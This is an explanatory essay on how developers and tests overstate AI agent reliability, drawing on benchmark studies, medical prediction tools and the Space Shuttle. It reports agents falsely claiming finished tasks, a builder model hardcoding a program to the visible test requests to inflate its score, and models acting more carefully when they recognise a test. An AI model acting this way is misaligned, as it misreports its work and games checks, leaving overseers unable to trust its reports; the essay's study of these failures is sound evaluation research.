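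Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed a task they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well. Rewording the task caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different search.

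The Princeton team behind the study publishes its current results online, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* advise developers to repeat each task, vary the inputs and test again at intervals. The leaderboard's pages for *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show why accuracy alone isn't enough:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
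| Consistency of outcomes (1 = every task always passes or always fails) | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Accuracy on reworded tasks, as a share of original accuracy | 0.872 | 1.000 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy would drop from 60% to about 53% when customers use different words, so a developer who tested only the original wording would overestimate it by about 7 points. Rewording did not lower GPT-5.5's accuracy, but its consistency was only slightly better than GPT-5.2's. A consistency score of 0.829 means that roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks sometimes passed and sometimes failed over five attempts. With so few tasks, small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.5 was better on all three measures, so the finding that reliability has hardly improved depends more on GAIA than on these airline tasks.

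A more recent study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem in models that almost always answer correctly. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each test was a single question, with no tools or long tasks. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used those answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged an estimated 86% when all 16 answers had to be right.

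If each of the 16 answers had independently had about a 97% chance of being correct, the result would have been only 60%. Errors therefore clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Repeating a question exposes the inconsistent errors, but a tester can find the consistent ones only by including the variant that causes them. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on just one of the four variants, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

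Small differences in accuracy on one try became large when every try had to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on single answers, less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 98%, but it was 29 points behind when all 16 answers had to be correct.

These figures overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Sixteen correct answers in a row is also a severe standard. People who answered one question from each family got 91% right on a single try, which is worse than the best models, so the study gives no reason to think people would do better over 16 answers. But it does show that "97% correct" poorly describes what someone who asks the same sort of question every day will experience.

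Adding more tasks will not solve this problem if each is run only once. A team that can do 1,000 runs and wants only the average success rate should use 1,000 different tasks. If it needs to know whether customers can rely on the agent repeatedly, it would learn more by using 200 tasks with five runs each and rewording the task in some of them.

### Taking the agent's word for it

Someone also has to decide whether each run succeeded. Checking the payments system after every test refund takes work, so a team may rely on the agent's closing message or have a second language model read the transcript and grade it.

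*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies what Advani calls false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the records show that it hasn't. The main data were 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, by agents built on eight families of models. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those failures, the agent claimed success in its closing message. In another 753, it admitted that it couldn't do the task, passed the customer to a person or asked whether to go ahead. The rest were unclear. Advani sorted the messages by searching for telltale phrases, and people who checked 200 of them agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

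The following failure rates use Advani's counts and assume that every successful run also reported success:

| Type of task | Failure rate from the database | Failure rate if the tester believes every claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 22% | 12% |
| Shop | 22% | 12% |
| Telecom | 11% | 11% |

On the airline and shop tasks, trusting the agent's own claims of success would nearly halve the measured failure rate. It would make hardly any difference on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but only one set of tasks has it, so something else about telecom could explain the difference.

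False claims made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. A team that compares versions of an agent by their own reports will therefore favour those that make more false claims. If the team launches the version that looks best out of twenty, it may have chosen that version because of its false claims, which are the fault the team most needed to find.

Advani found a higher rate on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, payment and shopping apps and then record whether they succeeded. In 76% of 1,879 failed runs, the agent recorded a success. These agents used much older models, such as GPT-4o. Advani left out runs that ended without a report and two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished. The 76% should not be taken as a rate for agents in general.

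Model judges did little better than the agent's own report. Advani had five models judge τ²-bench runs using several prompts, and measured how often a judge found a random false success more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing would score 50%, and no judge exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as proof. If staff could review only a tenth of the runs, picking them with the best judge would catch 13% of the false successes. A simple program trained on word patterns would catch 72%, although half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have overtaken, so a current model might do better.

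Model judges are less of a worry when they only compare a short answer with a known correct one, as in Humanity's First Exam. When a different model reviewed the answers marked wrong there, it flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. The review didn't check for wrong answers that the judge had accepted. Deciding whether a long conversation led to the right change in a database is much harder, particularly if the judge can't see the database.

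Coding agents make the same kind of false claim. Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, asked agents to install a program that looks for faults in software and run it on a real project. There were 35 such tasks. The researchers recorded how often an agent claimed success, then checked the results by hand. Some agents had stopped after showing that the program would start, or had run it on a toy example. These are five of the 16 combinations of agent and model:

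| Agent and model | Claimed success | Success after checking |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 98% | 6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% |
| ExecutionAgent, GPT-5-nano | 30% | 40% |
| AnalysisAgent, GPT-5-nano | 77% | 54% |
| AnalysisAgent, Gemini-3-Flash | 97% | 94% |

The claimed rates are averages over three runs and the checked rates come from one, so a gap of a few points isn't meaningful. ExecutionAgent sometimes did better than its claimed rate, but most gaps went the other way, and several were very large.

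Bouzenia and colleagues built AnalysisAgent with a separate model judge that looks for evidence before it accepts a claim of success. When they removed the judge in a further experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2, checked success fell from 89% to 69%, and claimed success fell from 97% to 77%. The judge improved the agent's work because a rejected claim sent the agent back to continue, but claims exceeded checked results by 8 points with or without the judge. Each version had only a single run of 35 tasks, so the identical gaps are partly luck. Still, a judge that improves an agent may not make its reported success rate trustworthy.

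If the shop ran ten thousand tests but relied on the agent's own reports to grade them, it would get a very precise failure rate of 12% when the true rate is 22%. It would be more useful for staff to check 200 claimed successes against the database. They would find about 24 false ones, or 12% of those claims. Removing that share from the 88% claimed success rate would leave about 78%.

Bad grading can also make an agent look worse than it is. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answers in the key. Accuracy was clearly higher on the 26 they kept. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident, and a developer who trusts the key will be too pessimistic.

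### Tasks that the test leaves out

Even with perfect grading, a test measures success only on the tasks it contains. Without a known distribution of real-world tasks to sample from, developers use the tasks they can get. These are likely to have clear right answers and tidy data, because those are the easiest to write and grade.

Suppose the refund agent fails on 3% of the kinds of request in its test. Another 5% of real requests come from people handling the account of a relative who has died, which the test doesn't cover, and the agent gets half of those wrong. Its failure rate in use is then

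$$0.95 \times 3\% + 0.05 \times 50\% \approx 5.4\%.$$

Nearly half of all failures come from a kind of request that the team never tested. Testing another 10,000 ordinary returns would only confirm the 3% figure. The team could find the problem by testing fifty requests about dead relatives' accounts, but only if someone thought to include them.

Agents scored close to the maximum when tools broke or data formats changed, but these tests were limited too. Rabanser and colleagues warn that they tried only some of the disruptions that agents meet in use. They did not test, for example, a move to a new version of an outside service or a reorganised database.

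A test can also overstate reliability if its conversations are shorter than those in real use. Soon after Microsoft released a preview of its Bing chatbot in 2023, users found that in long conversations it invented facts, became hostile and, in one case, urged a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited how long conversations could run. Whatever Microsoft had tested beforehand, short conversations could not have revealed a fault that appeared only in long ones, however many it ran.

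A test can also understate an agent's reliability. Engineers often fill tests with awkward cases to find faults, and Humanity's Last Exam consists entirely of questions chosen because they are hard for models. An agent might fail 20% of the cases in such a test but only 5% of real requests. Before correcting a score, a developer has to compare the test with real requests to find out whether the score is too high or too low.

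### When the model recognises the test

Even a test with the right tasks can overstate reliability if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves more carefully as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The clues can be ordinary, such as a customer called John Doe, an order number of 12345, an empty inbox, or a task that resembles a published benchmark. The model needn't intend to deceive. Developers train models partly on graded exercises, and a model may learn to take more care when its input looks like one.

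If a model recognises a share a of its test runs, the failure rate in the test is

$$f_{\text{test}} = a\,f_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,f_{\text{unaware}}.$$

Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in 1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the test runs, the test will show a rate of 3%. With real customers, whose requests it seldom mistakes for a test, it will skip the check about 5% of the time. Running a hundred times as many test conversations would still give 3%.

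Recognising a test probably affects rule-breaking more than skill. An agent that can't read a blurred receipt won't read it any better because it knows it is being tested, but it might be more careful about asking permission before it deletes a file. The bias could also run the other way. A model that treats a scenario as unreal may take a shortcut that it would avoid if a real customer's money were at stake, and the test would then make it look more dangerous than it is.

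OpenAI and other developers have tried to measure evaluation awareness. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, which gives a rough count of the runs affected. A model could also respond to the clues without mentioning them, so a low count doesn't prove that few runs were affected. A more direct check is to run the same tasks twice, once with the obvious clues and once with realistic names, order numbers and clutter. If the failure rate rises in the realistic version, evaluation awareness may have inflated the original score. But clutter also makes tasks harder, so the team would have to rule that out before attributing the rise to awareness.

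## Have developers of other systems overrated them?

Hardly anyone has compared a developer's forecast for an AI agent with the agent's failure rate in use. The record is longer for older systems, because hospitals, universities and accident investigators later measured the products that developers had made claims about. Most of those claims were published statements rather than private forecasts.

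### Hospital prediction tools

Epic Systems sells the software many American hospitals use to keep patient records. It also supplies models that predict outcomes such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic trains each model on data from a few hospitals and tells customers how accurate it is, usually by giving its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

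Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, gathered 22 independent studies of these models, covering more than 2.3 million patients:

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Independent average | Lowest and highest independent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first model) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
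| Death in the coming months (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | one study |

Every independent average is below Epic's figure, but the gap varies a lot. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The sepsis model beat that score by only about half as much as Epic reported, while the deterioration model beat it by nearly as much as Epic reported.

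AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how often it fails. A hospital still has to choose the score at which the model raises an alarm. In the University of Michigan sepsis study, the model caught a third of sepsis cases at the chosen threshold, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Patel and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps, including overfitting (fitting a model to quirks of its development data), different patients, changes over time and different alarm thresholds. Thresholds can't explain a lower AUROC, which doesn't depend on them. Different patients probably explain much of the gap for the end-of-life index, which scored 0.82 in a study of 215,731 older adults but 0.73 and 0.71 in the other two studies, which tested about 2,150 cancer patients in total. Ranking people by risk is harder when most of them are already very ill, and the averaging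 method gave these small studies nearly as much weight as the large one. For older people in general, the shortfall is probably closer to 0.07 than to 0.13.

The sepsis gap is harder to explain this way. All 11 results came from general hospital inpatients, and the best, 0.72, was below Epic's range. Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals with poor results may be less likely to publish, in which case the true average would be lower still. The opposite is also possible, since a paper showing that a popular tool fails may be easier to publish than one that confirms the vendor's figure.

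### A better forecast the second time

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. The first version had used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it may partly have been detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. The new version addressed criticisms like this and let each hospital adjust it to its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, where its AUROC was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, which was slightly too high for one system, about right for another and too low for the other two.

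Some features of the study favoured the model. All four health systems had adjusted it to their own patients, so the results don't apply to a hospital that uses it as delivered. On Epic's advice, the researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a routine blood count was ready. These patients, whom the hospitals still had to treat, made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The first model also did better than usual on the visits studied, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, but the new model still beat it at all four health systems.

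The result also depends on what the researchers count. The figures above give each hospital visit one result, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues measured how well each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases over a whole visit, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A vendor can therefore report an accurate AUROC and still leave a hospital with far more false alarms than the hospital expected.

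Epic may have forecast better the second time because it had learned from outside tests of the first model, or because local adjustment made new hospitals more like the ones it had tested. The study can't separate these explanations. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first model in August 2025, so they hadn't benefited from the improvement.

### When designers test their own tools

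Psychiatrists and prison staff use structured checklists to judge whether a patient or prisoner is likely to become violent. The people who design a checklist often publish studies of how well it works. They may also sell its manual, train its users or testify about it in court.

*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared studies by the designers of nine common violence risk assessment tools with independent studies of the same tools. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A tool that is no better than chance has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. If a tool flags 70% of later offenders, a ratio of 6.22 means that it also flags 27% of everyone else, while a ratio of 3.08 means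 that it flags 43%.

That is a large difference for anyone whose release depends on the result, but the evidence for it is fragile. Only 12 of the review's 104 groups of people came from studies by a tool's designers. The main analysis counted people at moderate risk as flagged. When Singh and colleagues counted them as low risk instead, they found no clear difference. The difference also shrank when they counted a tool's translators as designers, although translators often have a similar interest in its success.

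Earlier reviews disagreed about whether tools appear more accurate in their designers' own studies. Blair and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between predictions and outcomes in designers' studies of three tools, and 0.28 in independent ones. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had designed two of those tools, then added unpublished studies, removed overlapping samples and found similar accuracy in both groups. A master's thesis by Guy, supervised by designers of other tools, also found no effect of designer involvement. Singh and colleagues object that neither Harris's review nor Guy's formally tested the difference. Both reviews came from designers or their students, which is awkward, but including unpublished studies was an improvement. The question remains open.

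If the effect is real, it could arise without dishonesty. Designers may leave disappointing results unpublished. They may also train raters better, follow the manual more closely and use the tool on the kinds of people it was made for. In that case, their figure is correct for expert use but too high for everyone else. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training explained the difference, but training was reported for only about a third of the samples. None of the 25 studies by designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest, although 6 of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosure.

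Expert use could easily inflate an agent's score too. The engineers who built a refund agent know how to word its instructions and which version of the payments system it was built for. A shop that sets it up from the manual may get a less reliable agent, even if the engineers tested theirs honestly.

### Better methods, smaller losses

Makers' figures don't always shrink on new cases. Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, examined 18 models that predict death or a poor recovery after a serious brain injury. They graded the ten studies that had introduced the models for risk of bias, then collected 245 later tests on other patients. These are the median AUROCs:

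| Risk of bias in the original study | In the original study | On other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low (2 studies) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Unclear (2 studies) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| High (6 studies) | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The models from the weakest studies had the highest published accuracy but did no better than the others on new patients. These studies typically had too few patients for the number of predictors, handled missing data badly, or didn't properly test the model on data not used to build it.

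Poor statistics may not explain all of the loss. Three of the six high-risk studies introduced scoring systems for intensive-care patients in general, which later researchers tested on people with brain injuries. Some of the loss could come from that change of patients, which the analysis didn't adjust for. The low-risk group also contains only two studies. However, Retel Helmrich and colleagues cite a much larger study by Venema and others, which covered 1,147 tests of heart-disease models. It also found that models from high-risk studies ranked new patients less well.

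A customer who assumed every vendor's score was 10% too high would therefore underrate the systems of careful developers and still overrate those of careless ones. Asking how each developer produced its score would be better.

### The Space Shuttle

The medical studies compare published figures. The physicist Richard Feynman collected rarer evidence in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*: estimates of the Space Shuttle's reliability from different people inside and around the organisation that flew it. He did this for the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986.

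NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012), the Shuttles made 135 flights and two ended in disaster, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. Feynman spoke to the engineers after the Challenger accident, which may have made them more pessimistic, so the later flights are a fairer test. NASA lost one Shuttle in the 110 flights after Challenger. The chance of losing at least one in those flights was about 0.1% if the managers were right, and 67% if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight.

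Engineers didn't all agree, and the gloomiest estimate wasn't always the best. These are the estimates that Feynman recorded for a failure of the Shuttle's main engines:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

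VanHooser and Bradley report in *Space Shuttle Main Engine* (2011) that the engines never caused the loss of a flight, although one flight had to use a different orbit from the one planned. If the risk had been 2 in 100 per flight, NASA would have had only a 7% chance of flying 135 times without a loss, so the upper end of the independent engineer's estimate was probably too pessimistic. The record can't show whether Rocketdyne's or Marshall's estimate was closer, because even a risk of 1 in 300 would have given a 64% chance of no losses. NASA also improved the engines considerably over the years.

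Formal risk studies were more cautious than the managers but still too optimistic. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list early estimates of 1 in 35, 1 in 131 and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. After 30 years of flights, NASA analysts used a model to estimate that the risk of the first launch had been 1 in 12. At that constant risk, NASA would have expected to lose about two Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that just before the Challenger accident, the real risk was about five times what a detailed study would have found at the time, mainly because of dangers that analysts had missed or underrated. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute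 much of the optimism to leaving out human error.

NASA's managers rejected an outside view. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought mature rockets might fail 1 time in 50, and special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They gave no evidence that carrying a crew made a rocket that much more reliable.

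They also treated earlier successes as proof of safety. On some flights, hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, though the seals were not supposed to erode at all. On one flight, the damage reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared their reasoning to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. Hamlin (2011) later estimated in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources.

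The definition of failure changed as well. America's aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade in an engine as a failure. Some at NASA proposed counting only a broken blade, and by that definition, no engine had ever failed. A developer would do something similar by counting a refund as successful unless the customer complained.

Feynman thought that the managers might have exaggerated reliability to reassure the government and keep their funding, or that they might have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they had hardly spoken to their own engineers about it. He didn't decide which explanation was right, and we can't tell from the written estimates.

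Feynman did, however, praise the Shuttle's flight software. After the programmers had finished, a separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as serious. The group had found only about six unexpected errors in the whole programme. Feynman saw no slackening of standards, although some managers wanted to cut the tests to save money. The same agency, under the same financial pressure, judged some parts of the Shuttle much more strictly than others.

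### How far this applies to AI agents

These cases aren't a random sample. Investigators studied the Shuttle's estimates because a Shuttle had been destroyed, and no commission collects forecasts for rockets that fly safely. The Epic review is less open to this objection because it included every published test that met its criteria, whether the model did well or badly.

The medical evidence also shows little about what developers believed. In the brain-injury studies, the claims were most inflated where the methods were weakest, which suggests biased testing. The violence-risk results could be due to selective publication or to designers' careful use of their own tools. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model might have come from overfitting or from three hospitals where it happened to work unusually well. To learn what developers expect, researchers have to ask them, as Raymond Panko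 did in experiments with people who built spreadsheets.

The conditions that produced many of these errors also apply to AI agents. The developer chooses the test, often tries the agent in only a few workplaces, and benefits from a good result. A customer's refund policy or payments system may differ from those in the test as much as one hospital's patients differ from another's.

Independent checks also take time. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the earliest independent study of it included in the review by Patel and colleagues appeared in 2021. After a similar delay, the first independent figures for an agent could describe a version that nobody uses any more.

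## What does the evidence on AI agents show?

Testing whether developers overestimate their agents' reliability would require a register of dated failure-rate forecasts, each with a range, and an independent count of failures after launch. The register would have to cover many firms and include agents that firms withdrew early, since those probably did worst.

Comparing forecasts with results for 20 unrelated agent launches could reveal a strong bias, although detecting a mild one would take far more launches. If developers were as likely to forecast too many failures as too few, the chance that at least 15 of the 20 agents would fail more often than forecast is about 2%. The same launches would test for overprecision, meaning forecast ranges that are too narrow, because ranges meant to contain the result 90% of the time should contain about 18 of the 20 results.

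Hardly any public data compare developers' forecasts of their agents' reliability with how reliable the agents turned out to be. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-5.4's behaviour before releasing it, but one company's forecasts for one model don't show how accurate developers usually are. Surveys of failed AI projects count projects rather than runs. The closest evidence comes from programmers who forecast their own speed, coding agents that build other agents, models that predict their own success, and incident reports.

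### Programmers who felt faster

In early 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, split so that each would take an hour or two, and estimated how long the tasks would take with and without AI tools. For each task, METR then decided at random whether they could use AI.

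| | Effect of AI tools on working time |
|---|---|
| What the programmers forecast | 24% less |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less |
| What METR measured | 19% more |

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time for the measured effect. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, but even the low end is far from the forecast.

The programmers' belief afterwards is the more worrying result, because doing the work barely changed their minds. They never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way, so they had nothing to check their impression against. Agent developers can check more easily, since someone can look up whether a refund reached the right customer. The trial bears more directly on claims that need a comparison, such as "the agent makes fewer mistakes than our staff did", if nobody counted the staff's mistakes.

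The trial shows that skilled people can be sincerely wrong about what AI does for them. It doesn't estimate how far developers misjudge failure rates, because it measured time, as most research on the planning fallacy does, and its participants used the tools rather than built them.

METR's first trial is also out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools. Its 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

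METR doesn't trust these figures. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other programmers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. The blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) points out that readers who took the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain had misread it. METR thinks it likely that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its raw figures understate the effect.

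So a forecast of 24% that was badly wrong in early 2025 might have been about right a year later. Any correction for developers' optimism could become outdated in the same way if it relies on older models. METR also had trouble with recruitment and lost the programmers with the highest hopes for AI. A voluntary register of developers' forecasts could easily lose its most confident developers too.

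### Coding agents as builders

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, gave coding agents the developer's job of building other agents. Their benchmark has 25 tasks. In the ten "Creation" tasks, the builder starts with an empty folder. In the ten "Editing" tasks, it adds features to an existing product. In the five "Optimization" tasks, it tries to raise the score of an agent that already works.

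For each Creation task, the builder receives written requirements and two development cases. One task asks for an agent that translates scientific PDFs and produces a viewer showing the original beside the translation. One of its development cases is a four-page English document, including a crookedly scanned page, that the agent must translate into Chinese. The builder can submit its agent up to ten times in eight hours, and each time it gets a score and comments on the two development cases. The researchers then freeze the agent and run it on six held-out cases. In the PDF task, one of these is a two-column paper that the agent must translate into Japanese, including a paragraph that continues from one page to the next.

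A language model scores each result from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit. An agent that crashes, runs out of time or delivers nothing readable gets zero. An agent could average 50 by doing half of every job, so the average score isn't a success rate.

Five models each built an agent for each of the ten Creation tasks. The 50 agents averaged 11.2 on the held-out cases, and 20 of them scored zero. In 11 runs, the builder had reached at least 90 by the end of development, but the agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

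One of the most blatant examples was an agent, built by Qwen3.6, that was supposed to answer business questions about any database a user supplied. Qwen3.6 wrote a 2,073-line program that never called a language model. The program looked for phrases from the two visible requests and ran queries prepared for them. Its development score rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. Of the six held-out requests, five crashed the program in a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognise them, and the sixth failed because the program looked for a table that didn't exist.

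Wang and colleagues designed the held-out cases to test requirements that the visible examples left out, so the fall from over 90 to 9.9 has two causes. Some builders fitted their agents to the examples, but even an honest attempt could score 90 on two examples and then fail on a requirement that neither tested. The written requirements mentioned what the held-out cases tested, so a careful developer would have known that a score of 90 reflected only a small part of the job. Real customers might make more ordinary requests than those in the held-out cases, which would make the gap after launch smaller.

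Picking out the 11 runs with the highest development scores also exaggerates the gap, for the same reason that the best of 20 versions disappoints. A second experiment avoids this. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, built all ten agents again, and each agent had two and a half times as long to work on a case. These are five of the ten results:

| Agent to be built | Last development score | Held-out score |
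|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from documents | 98.8 | 81.2 |
| Translates scientific PDFs | 96.0 | 61.0 |
| Analyses databases | 94.0 | 70.0 |
| Proves theorems | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| Extracts data from web pages | 79.5 | 11.7 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 31.5 |

All ten agents scored higher in development than on new cases. But no fixed correction would make the development score a good forecast, since four agents with development scores between 94 and 100 scored from 17 to 81 on new cases. Each new-case score comes from a single build tested on six cases, so luck accounts for some of that spread.

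Many of the failures would have been easy to find. In the main experiment, 157 of the 270 held-out attempts with a recorded trace crashed, timed out or otherwise failed to deliver anything valid. A developer who tried a handful of new requests would have noticed many of these before launch. Reading the code would have been much less useful. When a model reviewed the source code of every agent, those that scored zero on the held-out cases got 44.2 for their code on average, and those that scored above zero got 45.8. (These averages leave out Qwen3.6, which did worst on both counts.)

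### A fairer comparison

The Optimization tasks give better evidence about overestimation because the researchers drew the development and held-out cases from the same pool, so the held-out cases were not designed to be harder. Each builder started with a working agent for one of five existing benchmarks, in areas such as customer service and web research. It could test its changes on 10 to 50 development cases over up to five rounds, and the researchers kept the version with the highest development score.

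On average, the chosen version scored 13.1 points higher than the original agent on the development cases and 1.8 points higher on the held-out ones. A developer who reported the development result would have overstated the improvement by about 11 points. In nine of the 25 runs, the agent improved on the development cases and got worse on the held-out ones. The held-out results varied so much between runs that the average gain of 1.8 points could be due to chance.

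Both fitting and luck contributed. Wang and colleagues found that builders had specialised their agents to the visible tasks in 14 of the 25 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, had its office-work agent identify task types by keyword and follow instructions written for the visible types. This raised the agent's development score by 59 points but lowered its held-out score by 15. Luck affected which round the researchers picked as best, because in 19 runs the top round led the runner-up by at most one solved case. The benchmarks are noisy enough to affect such close results. When the researchers repeatedly tested the unchanged starting agents, scores typically varied by 4.5 to 20.8 points, depending on the benchmark.

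Giving builders more examples didn't reliably help. In a small experiment on two Creation tasks, the average held-out score was about 30 points higher when the builder had two development cases than when it had none. Adding two more cases made no difference to the PDF translator and lowered the slide-making agent's score from 33.5 to 15.2. That drop may well be chance, since there were only three builds per condition, but the experiment gives no sign that a few more examples solve the problem.

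All of these builders were AI models, so the results are limited evidence about people. A human engineer who has met the customers might be less likely to write a program that works for exactly two requests. The study didn't test people on the same tasks, so it can't show how large any difference is. It may not matter much to the growing number of firms that use AI to build their agents. If a shop asks a coding agent to build its refund agent, the development score may be the main thing the shop's manager sees.

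In 23 of the 42 final reports on Creation tasks, the builder claimed that the work was complete, and its own records contradicted six of these claims. In the other 19, the builder admitted that something was unfinished or broken, and the records contradicted none of these admissions. A builder's admission of failure is therefore better evidence for a manager than its claim of success. However, Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as false merely because the agent later failed on held-out cases, so the comparison favors the builders.

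An agent's past success doesn't guarantee that it will succeed again. GPT-5.6 Sol added the same feature to a tutoring product three times under identical conditions, and the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A firm that got the 90.5 result first would expect too much of the next attempt.

*AgentSWE* provides evidence only about test scores, because nobody asked the builders what held-out score they expected. A builder that reached 90 might have correctly reported, if asked, that the rest of the requirements were untested.

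### Asking the agent how it will do

Other researchers have asked models for forecasts directly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 programming tasks that typically needed changes to about four files. After a coding agent had finished a task, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the result was correct. This second agent could read the files but couldn't run the tests. In a separate condition, it saw only the task and the original code, before any attempt at a solution.

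The last two columns give the AUROC, which here measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

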